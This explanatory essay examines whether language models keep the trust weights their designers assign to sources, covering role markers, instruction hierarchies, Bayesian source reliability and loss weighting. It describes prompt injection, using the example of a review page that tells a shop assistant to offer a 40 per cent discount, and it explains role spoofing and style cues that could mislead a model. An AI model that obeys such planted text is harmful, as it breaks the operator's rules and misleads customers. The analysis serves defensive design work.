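# Do trained AI systems keep the trust their designers assign to information sources?

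## What a trust weight is and where designers put it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they receive text from the people who wrote the training data, the company that deploys the assistant, the user, and the owners of the web pages that the assistant looks up. Designers want some of these sources to count more than others. They want a medical guideline to influence the model's answer more than a forum post does, and they want the deploying company's rules to override a line of text on a stranger's web page.

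A trust weight is how far a system moves its belief or behaviour towards what a given source says or asks. Some trust weights are designer-assigned, meaning that the people who build the system set them on purpose. The model learns others from its data without anyone choosing them. Reliability is how often a source is right, whatever weight it gets. A designer who has assigned a weight needs to know whether it lasts through the rest of the model's training and into use.

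### How a model learns and what it reads

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Each prediction has an error, called the loss, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. This process does not mark sentences as true or false.

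Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, often sample conversations containing the replies the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a person or an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes replies like the highly graded ones more likely. Developers call these stages post-training, though the border with pretraining is loose. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes including question-and-answer data in pretraining, with the same separator token that the model's chat format uses. All the stages adjust the same parameters, and the model doesn't store a trust weight as a separate number that later training could leave unchanged.

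A trained chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, just as it read its training text. Software called the chat template joins the pieces of the conversation and starts each with a role marker, a special token that indicates whether the text comes from the system prompt (the deploying company's standing instructions), the user, a tool such as a web search, or the model itself. In the language model vocabulary described in *Supernova* (2025), entry 8 marks system instructions, entry 9 a user's message, entry 10 the assistant's reply and entry 12 the response of an external tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that other model families mark the same roles with different tokens. Some use a general boundary token followed by the ordinary word "user" or "tool".

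Only the template can insert the special tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a customer types the characters of one, the software splits them into ordinary text tokens, so the real marker and its imitation differ in the model's input even when they look the same on a screen. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last real marker, which even a very small network can do. Whether a given model does this depends on its training, because role markers get their meaning only from training.

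The marker also identifies only the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it. In the notation of *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), tool results can go under either the tool role or the user role. If a developer pastes a web page into the user's message, the page gets the user's marker, so it ranks the same as the user's own words under any ranking of markers.

### The weight as a number

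Suppose a bicycle shop runs an assistant on its website. The system prompt tells the assistant to answer questions about the shop's bicycles and never to promise a discount. A customer asks how far a certain electric bicycle goes on one charge. The assistant would answer 100 kilometres from its training alone. It looks the bicycle up and finds a review page that gives 200 kilometres. It tells the customer 130 kilometres.

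Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, write such a change of answer as

posterior = prior + α(claim − prior)

The prior is the model's answer before it sees the claim, the posterior is its answer afterwards, and α is the trust weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues get the two answers by asking the model a question, telling it that a named source gave a certain figure, and asking again. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives when asked. In the example, 130 = 100 + α(200 − 100), so α is 0.3, which means the model's answer moved three tenths of the way to the page's figure. If α is 0, the page makes no difference. If α is 1, the model adopts the page's figure, and if α is negative, its answer moves away from that figure.

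A single α is hard to interpret. A value of 0.3 may reflect a low weight on the review page or a model so sure of its 100 kilometres that no source would shift it much. Changing only the name of the source, while keeping the question and the claim fixed, helps separate these explanations. If the model moves to 180 when the same 200 comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, α is 0.8, and the difference of 0.5 is due to the source. Judging whether the data sheet deserves the extra weight requires comparing α with reliability across many sources. The correlation between the two is called source discernment.

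### Believing a source and obeying it

Lower down, the review page also contains an instruction for AI assistants to offer visitors 40 per cent off. The α of 0.3 does not apply to that instruction. However accurate the page is about electric bicycles, the assistant should give the instruction no weight.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude is meant to act on. These are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Web pages, shared documents and search results are not principals. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an instruction inside an email as a fact about the email, which it should consider when working out how to serve its principals. How much Claude should believe a source is a matter of degree. Claude may reasonably trust the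 output of a well-established programming tool, even though the tool has no authority to instruct it, and should be sceptical of a low-quality website.

An assistant may also have to follow a source's instructions without fully believing its claims. The customer is a principal, so the assistant should answer in French if the customer asks it to. But if the customer says that the manager promised a discount last week, that is a claim, and the assistant has to decide how far to believe it. The shop's system prompt outranks the customer on instructions, but it may still contain an out-of-date range for the bicycle. So the designated authority, the source that the designers want the system to believe or obey above others, may well be the manufacturer for facts and the shop for instructions.

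The formula for α does not carry over neatly to obedience, because a reply either promises the discount or withholds it. An obedience weight instead shows up as how often replies follow each source over many conversations in which two sources ask for incompatible things.

The separation is hard to teach because the same words can fall on either side of it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company. Someone outside the company emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is material to report, but if the user has asked the assistant to respond to them, the same text is a request to disclose the date, which the system prompt forbids. Likewise, if the bicycle shop's customer says "do the battery reset the way this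 page describes", the page's steps become part of the customer's request and carry only the customer's authority. Prompt injection is the illegitimate version, in which text from a low-ranked source, such as a web page, gets a model to treat it as an instruction from a higher-ranked one.

### Five places to put the weight

A designer can start by weighting the training loss. A loss weight multiplies an example's contribution to the training error, so the total becomes w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …, where ℓ is the error on one example and w is its loss weight. With w = 3 for manufacturers' manuals and w = 1 for forum posts, an error on a manual counts three times as much in training as the same error on a post. The model will then predict manuals better and will probably have their figures as its prior. But it will not necessarily move further towards a manual that someone quotes in a conversation, which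 is the movement α measures.

A source label, or provenance tag, is text or a special string attached to a document to identify its source. If documents under one label fit the rest of the data and documents under another repeatedly contradict it, a model will predict better by treating the two differently, and training may teach it to do so. The designer chooses the label, but how much weight the model gives it depends on the data.

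Designers usually put trust weights for obedience in a trained ranking of roles, the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instruction the model follows when two conflict. The developer collects conversations in which, for example, a web page contradicts the system prompt, and rewards replies that follow the system prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a ranking, which gives every policy and instruction an authority level. OpenAI deliberately keeps token formats and training recipes out of the Spec, so outsiders can learn from the published ranking which weights the company intends, but not which cue in the input signals them. Anthropic uses a similar method. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses its constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Developers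 can train in weights for belief the same way. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, include advice on weighting search results of differing reliability in their list of guidelines that Anthropic might provide.

Designers can also use the architecture to distinguish sources. Edelman and colleagues mention proposals for role embeddings, in which each role has its own set of numbers that the network adds to its representation of every token in a message. Every token of a web page returned by a tool is then marked as tool output, not just the token at the start of the message. Other proposals leave gaps in the position numbering between messages or feed each role to the model in a separate stream. All of these make it easier to recover where a passage came from, but training still has to teach the model what to do with that information.

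Finally, designers can put the weight in software outside the model. The shop can filter the pages the assistant fetches, check replies before customers see them, or give the assistant no means of issuing a discount. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of a product outside the model. Kariyappa and Suh propose two monitors. One looks for conflicting instructions in the conversation while the model generates its main reply. The other reviews the draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction. Retraining the model doesn't change a rule written in ordinary code, but it could change how these monitors behave, because each is another run of the same model.

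### Four ways a weight can be missing

Suppose the shop's assistant promises the 40 per cent discount one day. That reply alone doesn't show what happened to the trust weight, because a model that ranks its sources correctly may still make an occasional mistake. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three ways a reply can go wrong. The model can miss the relevant instruction, find it but resolve the conflict wrongly, or resolve the conflict correctly in its written reasoning and then give a reply that contradicts that reasoning. If the assistant keeps promising discounts, though, the designer has to consider four explanations, which need different fixes.

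The model may never have learned the weight. The training conversations may have covered only discounts on accessories. OpenAI lists incomplete coverage among the reasons its models depart from its Spec, along with training that lags behind the latest revision. This explanation can be tested on the copy of the model saved directly after the training that should have instilled the weight. If that copy treats the shop's prompt no differently from a web page, even in plain cases with every cue in its usual place, it never learned the weight. For weights that govern belief, Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguish two failures. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge the source well and fail to apply that judgement when it updates. Asking the model to rate the source before it gives its second answer shows which failure occurred.

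The weight may also have attached to a different cue that usually went with the marker. Edelman and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversations, several rules identify the speaker almost perfectly. A model can rely on the real marker, on anything that resembles a marker, or on style, since short requests mostly come from users and structured data mostly comes from tools. Training rewards all of these rules equally, so a model that learned the wrong one passes any test made up of ordinary conversations and fails when the cues conflict. A designer can check for this by placing a request in a customer's style under the tool marker, and text in the style of a tool result under the user marker. If the model obeys according to style, more training on ordinary conversations is unlikely to help, because those conversations fit both rules.

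A third possibility is that later training changed the weight. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so there is plenty of later training that could do this. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec. To test this possibility, the designer runs the same set of conversations through copies of the model saved before and after the suspect round. If that round changed the weight, the earlier copy sides with the shop and the later one does not. The set must include conversations in which style and marker disagree. Otherwise the designer may conclude that the later round destroyed a weight on the marker, when the weight was always on style and the round changed only how the model responds to style.

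In the remaining case, the system gives a source less weight because it has evidence against that source. This need not be a fault. Anthropic wants Claude to trust the programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, and to trust an operator less if the operator asks for clearly harmful behaviour. Similarly, if the manufacturer's data sheet puts the bicycle's range at 2,000 kilometres, the assistant should be warier of the sheet's other figures. This case is identifiable because the weight changes with the evidence while the parameters stay the same. If the absurd figure is removed from the conversation, the rest of the sheet regains its weight, and if an equally absurd figure is added to a rival source, that source loses weight. Editing the conversation will not restore a weight that later training has reduced.

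The test is harder to run when the evidence is in the training data, for example in thousands of complaints about this manufacturer's range figures. Removing it would mean training a copy of the model without those documents. An easier check is whether the model doubts only the range figures, because complaints about range give it little reason to distrust the data sheet on wheel size.

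## Working out how long an assigned weight should last

Complaints about a manufacturer's range figures should lower the assistant's trust in them. To tell a justified loss of trust from damage done by later training, a designer needs to know how far the trust should have fallen. One way to find out is to calculate how far an ideal reasoner's trust would fall given the same evidence. The assigned weight is then treated as a prior probability, the probability the reasoner gives to the source being right before seeing the evidence.

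This fits with α, which is how far an answer moves towards a claim, as a share of the distance between them. If the reasoner, after hearing the claim, thinks it has probability p of being right and that a wrong claim carries no information, its best estimate moves a fraction p of the way to the claim, so α equals p.

### When someone checks the claims

Bayes' rule gives the change that evidence should make to the odds between two hypotheses:

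posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis ÷ its probability under the second)

Suppose the data sheet comes either from a careful firm, which gets 95 per cent of its figures right, or from a careless one, which gets 60 per cent right. The reasoner starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the firm is careful. Someone measures one figure and finds it wrong. A careless firm makes errors eight times as often as a careful one (40 per cent against 5), so the odds drop to 19 to 8. A second error lowers them to 19 to 64. Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

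A real source's reliability could be any number from 0 to 1, and the Beta distribution is a convenient way to spread belief over that range. Beta(a, b) gives each reliability x a density proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). If the source then gets r claims right and w wrong, the probability of that record given x is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ʷ. Multiplying the density by this probability adds the exponents, so the new belief is Beta(a + r, b + w). The starting values a and b therefore work like counts of right and wrong claims the reasoner had already seen.

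Suppose the designer assigns the data sheet 95 per cent trust and gives that prior the weight of 100 observations, making it Beta(95, 5). Someone then checks 400 of the sheet's figures and finds 240 right, or 60 per cent. The belief becomes Beta(335, 165), and trust falls to 335/500, or 67 per cent. This is a weighted average in which the prior's 95 per cent counts for one fifth and the checks' 60 per cent for four fifths. After n checks, the prior's share is 100/(100 + n), which is a half at 100 checks and a twentieth at 1,900. An ideal weight therefore shrinks as more claims are checked, regardless of how much time passes.

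The designer has to choose both a level of trust and the number of observations it is worth, and the second is easy to forget. The 400 checks would bring the same 95 per cent down to 61 if it were worth only 10 observations, but only to 94 if it were worth 10,000. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) deals with this choice for tuberculosis tests that have no perfect reference to compare them with. It takes a published range for a test's accuracy, uses the midpoint as the mean and a quarter of the width as the standard deviation, and solves for a and b. A range of 70 to 80 per cent gives Beta(224.25, 74.75), which is worth 299 observations. By the same method, a designer who puts trust in the data sheet at between 91 and 99 per cent is giving it a weight of about 118 observations.

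The calculation also assumes the checks are never wrong. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that this invites a regress, because something has to justify full trust in the final observation. They still think the distinction between a test and a later known outcome is useful in practice. But faulty checks can cause large errors. If the checker of a series of yes/no claims is wrong at random one time in ten, a source that is right 95 per cent of the time will appear to be right 86 per cent of the time, and more checking will make the reasoner more confident in the wrong figure.

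### When nobody checks

Most of what a model reads comes with no such check. Suppose two sources, A and B, answer the same yes/no questions, disagree on 40 per cent of them and never err together. Exactly one is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to 40 per cent. A might err on 5 per cent of the questions and B on 35, or the reverse. An observer would see the same answers equally often in either case. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and a designer who starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A should still hold those odds after a million questions.

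Statisticians call a model non-identified when different values of its unknowns produce the same distribution of observable data. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, splits the unknowns of many such models into a part the data can determine and a part they can't. Here the data determine the total error of 40 per cent, but not A's share of it. With unlimited data, the reasoner becomes certain of the total, and its belief about A's share becomes whatever its prior implied for that total.

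Trust in A can fall without anyone checking its claims. If the designer gave A and B identical priors, each ends up with an expected error of 20 per cent. If the designer gave A a tight prior and B a loose one, the system attributes nearly all the error to B. The assigned weight then lasts, but that isn't evidence that it was right.

Two reasoners with different priors could disagree about A forever. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that in any standard model where the reasoners know how informative their evidence is, adding a vanishingly small doubt about this in a certain way leaves them disagreeing substantially in the long run.

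The standard method for judging sources without an answer key dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated patients' true responses from the answers in their records. Their model, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it, gives every question a hidden true answer and every source a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true one. The key assumption is that sources err independently given the true answer. An algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers, by a vote that takes account of each source's matrix, and re-estimating the matrices as if those answers were correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining labels when several language models label the same items and each may have a systematic bias.

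Two sources are too few even for this. Ling and colleagues count five unknowns for a pair of yes/no tests: two kinds of accuracy for each test, and how common the disease is. The four possible pairs of results give only three independent frequencies, so at least two unknowns need an informative prior. They add that the prior heavily influences the results of such models.

A third source can settle the matter. Call a source's accuracy minus its error rate its edge. If errors are independent and the true answers are half yes and half no, then the rate at which two sources agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is the product of their edges. A and B agree on 60 per cent and disagree on 40, so their product is 0.20. Suppose a third source, C, agrees with A on 77 per cent of the questions and with B on about 57, which gives products of 0.54 and 0.133. Then

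(A's edge)² = 0.20 × 0.54 ÷ 0.133 = 0.81

so A's edge is 0.9 and A errs on 5 per cent of the questions. The same method gives about 39 per cent for B (a little more than before, because independent sources sometimes err together) and 20 per cent for C. If A and B exchanged error rates, C would agree more often with B.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that a more general version of this calculation converges on the true accuracies. They have to assume that most sources are better than chance, because sources that were all usually wrong would produce the same pattern of agreement. An edge of −0.9 has the same square, 0.81, as an edge of 0.9.

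Independence is the harder assumption to meet, since websites copy from one another. If C repeats B, the two always agree, so their product is 1, and the formula gives B a perfect record and A an error rate of 40 per cent. Adding more copies of B would not correct this. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* defends independence on the grounds that some of its tests detect antibodies and others detect the bacterium's own antigens. For bicycles, a similar case could be made for a laboratory measurement and a customer's ride log, but not for two review sites that both quote the data sheet.

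Two sources can also be enough if they both answer two pools of questions and "yes" is the correct answer more often in one pool than in the other. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's rule that R tests need at least R/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, which is two populations for two tests and one for three. Gustafson warns that the estimates become poor when the two rates are close. Having as many independent frequencies as unknowns isn't always sufficient either, and Gustafson cites a model with nine of each that is still non-identified.

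### Certainty

A designer could try to protect a weight by setting it to exactly 100 per cent. Odds of 1 to 0 stay the same whatever ratio multiplies them, so no evidence can lower such a weight, or raise a weight of exactly zero. Any trust short of 100 per cent can still be lost, however high it is. If the odds are a million to one that the manufacturer is careful, seven errors in a row would turn the odds against it, because together they divide the odds by 8⁷, or about two million. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

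A reasoner that cannot correct one belief will also misjudge the sources that contradict it. If it is certain of the data sheet and someone's measurements contradict 160 figures, it must conclude that the measurements were wrong 160 times, and it will trust that person less on other subjects too. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Two more papers there would strengthen a candidate's case for promotion, but two thousand more should make the president doubt the description of the journal. A president who was certain of the description would have to conclude that the candidate was a prodigy.

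Certainty about one's own judgement does similar damage. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who never learn the truth and rate each source by how well its reports correlate with their own reasoning. Each person is certain they are unbiased. In the simplest version, where people know how accurate their reasoning is, their trust in a source equals that correlation divided by the accuracy of their reasoning. Suppose someone's reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with their party's line. A worthless source that only repeats the party line has a correlation of 0.1 with this reasoning, so the person rates its accuracy at 0.5. They rate an unbiased source with a true accuracy of 0.4 at 0.4, and so trust the worthless source more. The distortion grows as the person's own reasoning gets weaker.

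None of this is an argument against an obedience weight of zero, because a source's accuracy has no bearing on its authority. But who wrote a given message is a factual question, and certainty about the answer would be harmful. For example, an assistant certain that everything under the user's marker came from the user could never notice that the user had pasted in a stranger's web page.

### Judging a source by what it says

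When no outcomes are available, a reasoner can still judge a source by comparing its claims with the reasoner's existing beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based (or expectation-based) updating, and contrast it with outcome-based updating, which relies on checking claims against outcomes. In their example, someone tells you that the Earth is flat, which should make you think the idea very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable.

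The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), give a simple version. A reliable source asserts a claim exactly when it is true, and an unreliable one asserts it at random, here half the time. Suppose the reasoner trusts a source at 90 per cent, and the source asserts something to which the reasoner had given a probability of 1 per cent. A reliable source would do this 1 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent, so

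new trust = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009/0.059 ≈ 15 per cent

Belief in the claim rises from 1 to about 16 per cent. If the claim had started at 10 per cent, trust would have fallen only to 64 per cent, and at 50 per cent trust would not have changed. So α should be smaller for surprising claims than for plausible ones from the same source. A designer who measures α only with surprising claims could conclude that the system has lost the assigned weight when it is properly discounting those claims.

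This result is sound if the 1 per cent prior is sound. But suppose the source was right and the prior was mistaken. If the source then makes a second true claim, on another subject where the reasoner is equally mistaken, trust in the source drops from 15 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, and belief in the second claim reaches only 1.4 per cent. Each time the source corrects one of the reasoner's errors, its next correction has less effect.

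Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows a source to be anything from perfectly reliable to a consistent liar, with a Beta distribution over the range. This makes a worse outcome possible, in which a source's true reports strengthen the reasoner's mistakes. Suppose the reasoner starts with Beta(2, 1), which is 67 per cent trust, and the source asserts two separate claims that the reasoner had put at 1 per cent. Trust falls to about 50 per cent and then to 40. Below 50, the model treats the source as more often wrong than right, so a third such assertion lowers the reasoner's belief in the claim, even if all three claims are true.

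There is a case for updating this way, since readers and listeners seldom learn how things turned out and ignoring an absurd claim seems unreasonable. Von Sydow and colleagues cite experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people do it. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to test whether it makes beliefs more accurate. The simulated agents started with 66 per cent trust and received ten pieces of evidence about one claim. Some updated their trust by Olsson's method and others kept it fixed. The two groups did about equally well, though the updaters did slightly worse when the source was highly reliable. Neither group coped with a consistent liar, although Olsson's model can represent one. The updaters did better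 than the other group when the agents began with accurate knowledge of how often such claims are true, but large errors remained.

Part of the trouble is a shortcut in how Olsson's agents update. After one report, belief in the claim and trust in the source depend on each other, but the agents treat them as independent when they process the next report. The order of the evidence then affects the result. An agent with fixed trust returns to its original belief after hearing one report for a claim and one against it, while an agent that updates its trust doesn't. A reasoner could avoid this by recomputing everything from the original priors after each report, but it would still have no independent check on those priors.

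Von Sydow and colleagues then let 50 agents talk to one another for 50 rounds. The agents that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but the fixed-trust agents later caught up, and overtook them when the evidence was right only 66 per cent of the time. Some groups of updating agents had split into camps with opposite beliefs, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view. Von Sydow and colleagues argue that, in the very long run, an isolated agent with fixed trust would get closer to the truth than any of them, provided its evidence was better than chance. These results favour leaving an assigned weight alone until someone has checked some claims, at least where the system's own beliefs are doubtful.

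### What to expect from a trained model

If a language model learned as an ideal reasoner does, a designer could use the data that came after a source was assigned a weight to predict how long that weight would last. The weight would fade at a calculable rate where later text revealed which claims were right, and otherwise stay the same. A source that often contradicted the model's existing beliefs would lose weight, even if it was right.

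Pretraining, however, rewards predicting text, so the main check on a document is whether it agrees with other documents. Copied errors then count as confirmation, as they did when C repeated B. A second pass over the same document also changes the parameters, although an ideal reasoner would learn nothing new from it.

How long an assigned weight lasts also depends on the size of the learning step. When a new claim turns out right or wrong, the Beta calculation moves trust towards 1 or 0 by a fraction 1/(100 + n) of the remaining distance, where n is the number of checks so far, including the new one. The steps therefore shrink as evidence accumulates. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, has no such count built in. In the simplest case, a single number starts at 0.95 and moves one hundredth of the way towards each outcome. It finishes at 20 per cent if the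 240 right claims come before the 160 wrong ones, and at 93 per cent if the order is reversed. If the claims come in random order, it ends near 61 per cent on average, and the designer's 95 per cent keeps less than 2 per cent of the influence, compared with a fifth in the Beta calculation. These figures show how the order of training can change a weight when the evidence stays the same, but they don't forecast what a language model will do, because it has billions of parameters and a more elaborate training procedure.

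When the data can't distinguish A from B, Bayes' rule leaves the assigned odds unchanged. Gradient training doesn't guarantee this, so fine-tuning on customer service conversations could change the weight even if they contain no evidence about A. A designer also can't normally train in a weight of exactly 0 or 1, because the model gives every possible next token some probability. A weight close to 0 or 1 may last only because no counterexample appears in training. When one does appear, a confident wrong prediction produces a larger correction than a less confident one.

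A designer can test whether order affects trust by training two copies of a model on the same checked claims, one with the source's errors early and the other with them late. An ideal reasoner would end up with the same trust in the source either way, so if the copies differ by more than training runs ordinarily do, the difference comes from the training procedure.

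## Weighting the training data by source

The simplest way to favour a source in training is to give its documents a loss weight above 1, or to put extra copies of them in the data. The two methods are nearly interchangeable, because three copies of a manual move the parameters in about the same direction as one copy with a loss weight of 3, but in three smaller steps.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives its classical justification. Suppose manuals make up 10 per cent of the training text but half of the text the model will predict in use. If each manual gets a loss weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and everything else gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, the average training loss becomes an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

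Source weights have a lasting effect on a small model because it can't fit every training example. A straight line, for instance, can't pass through every point on a curve, and the weights determine which points it misses. A large neural network can often fit every example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to distribute.

### Why the effect fades when a network can fit everything

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how loss weights affect such a network. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting the two classes' losses at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the classifiers assigned many more test images to the class with the larger weight. This effect faded over 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), until the fraction of test images classified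 as dogs no longer depended on the loss weights. Classifiers trained with different weights also came to give individual images the same label about as often as classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters.

The same thing happened with text when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore stop while a weight still has a strong effect, but the strength of that effect depends on when the developer stops.

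The fading comes from the shape of the loss. Take a classifier with a single input x, which computes the score kx + b and decides by whether the score is positive or negative. It has two training examples. One is at x = 1, should score positive and has a loss weight of w. The other is at x = −1, should score negative and has a weight of 1. An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, so the margins here are k + b and k − b. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls almost exponentially as the margin grows, so the total is roughly

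w·e^−(k + b) + e^−(k − b)

For any k, this is smallest when b = ½ ln w. The boundary between the two classes is where the score is zero, at x = −(ln w)/2k. With w = 256 and k = 5, it lies at −0.55, more than halfway from the midpoint to the less important example. But once both examples are on the correct side, increasing k always lowers the loss, so k keeps growing during training. The boundary is at −0.055 when k = 50 and at −0.0055 when k = 500. Whatever the weight, it approaches the midpoint, where the smaller of the two margins is as large as possible.

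As the parameters of a network trained on many examples grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to account for almost all of the remaining loss, so their positions determine the boundary. A loss weight of w only adds a constant, ln w, to margins that keep growing.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers that can separate the data, weighted and unweighted training end at the same maximum-margin boundary. The weights change only how quickly training gets there. Their upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This slow convergence is consistent with the hundreds of epochs Byrd and Lipton needed to see the effect of the weights disappear.

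If this explanation is right, L2 regularisation should help, because it penalises large parameters, which stops k from growing and leaves the boundary displaced. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and it restored none of the effect. L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy, though, because the strength of a trust weight then depends on a setting that developers normally choose for other reasons.

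In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, every version classified half of the test images as dogs, the correct proportion. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, and dropout did not. But when Vo removed most of the cats or most of the dogs from the training data, neither the weights nor L2 regularisation corrected the resulting bias.

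Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the problem to the exponential loss and proposes a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead. In the two-example classifier, a loss of 1/margin would keep the weighted example's margin at √256 = 16 times the other's, however large k became. Wang's loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 per cent over weighted cross-entropy. But language models are trained with cross-entropy, so weighting their usual loss doesn't give this protection.

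Weights still change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of the network, training ends at the same result with or without weights.

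Deleting data has a more lasting effect than down-weighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class, the trained classifiers favoured the other class, and weighting the loss did not reverse this. If a model can fit all of its data, a designer who wants forum posts to count for less should remove some of them.

### Where a weight lasts

Xu and colleagues also study data that the model can't separate with any boundary it can draw. On that part of the data, the weights determine the final solution, and more training doesn't remove their effect. Vo's experiments include such a case, in which a linear classifier was trained on two interlocking crescents of points. After 10,000 epochs, it still made more of its errors on the class with the lower weight. A small neural network, which could separate the crescents, reached the same result whatever the weights were.

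The change from one case to the other is gradual. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining only a network's last layer, where the examples usually outnumber the parameters. Weights worked there, but they had to be larger than the usual rule suggests. If a rare class makes up 20 per cent of the examples, the usual weight for it is 80/20 = 4. With one parameter for every five examples, their formula gives 7. With two or more parameters for every five examples, no finite weight gives the two classes equal error rates.

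A language model can't separate its training data when two sources complete the same text differently. Suppose manuals give a bicycle's range as 100 kilometres, forum posts give 200, and the words before the number are the same in both. No setting of the parameters can predict both numbers with certainty. Ordinary labelling mistakes are different because a network can memorise the label of each distinct example. Byrd and Lipton gave 5 per cent of their training photographs the wrong label, and the effect of the weighting still faded because the network could memorise them.

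Let nA be the number of manuals, nB the number of forum posts, and wA and wB their loss weights. If the model gives the manuals' figure the probability p, its total loss on the disputed number is

−wA·nA·ln p − wB·nB·ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

p = wA·nA/(wA·nA + wB·nB)

With 100 manuals at weight 10 and 1,000 forum posts at weight 1, p is 1,000/2,000, or 50 per cent. If the forum grows to 4,000 posts, p falls to 1,000/5,000, or 20 per cent. The designer would then have to raise the manuals' weight to 40 to bring p back to 50 per cent.

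The loss weight still has its full effect in this example. Without it, the odds in favour of the manuals' figure would be 1 to 40, and with it they are 1 to 4. A weight of 10 always multiplies the odds by 10, but each new forum post lowers the odds it multiplies. To distinguish this dilution from the fading that Byrd and Lipton found, a designer can train a second copy of the model with every loss weight set to 1. With fading, the two copies' answers converge as training on the same data continues. With dilution, both copies shift towards the forum's figure as posts accumulate, but their odds stay a factor of 10 apart.

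The formula counts each copy as a separate document. If 3,999 of the forum posts copied the first one, the best prediction would still give them the weight of 4,000 documents. The result is only the model's prior, and α can't be inferred from it. If the software always picks the most probable answer, a model with a prior of 20 per cent for the manuals' figure gives the forum's figure every time, rather than four times in five.

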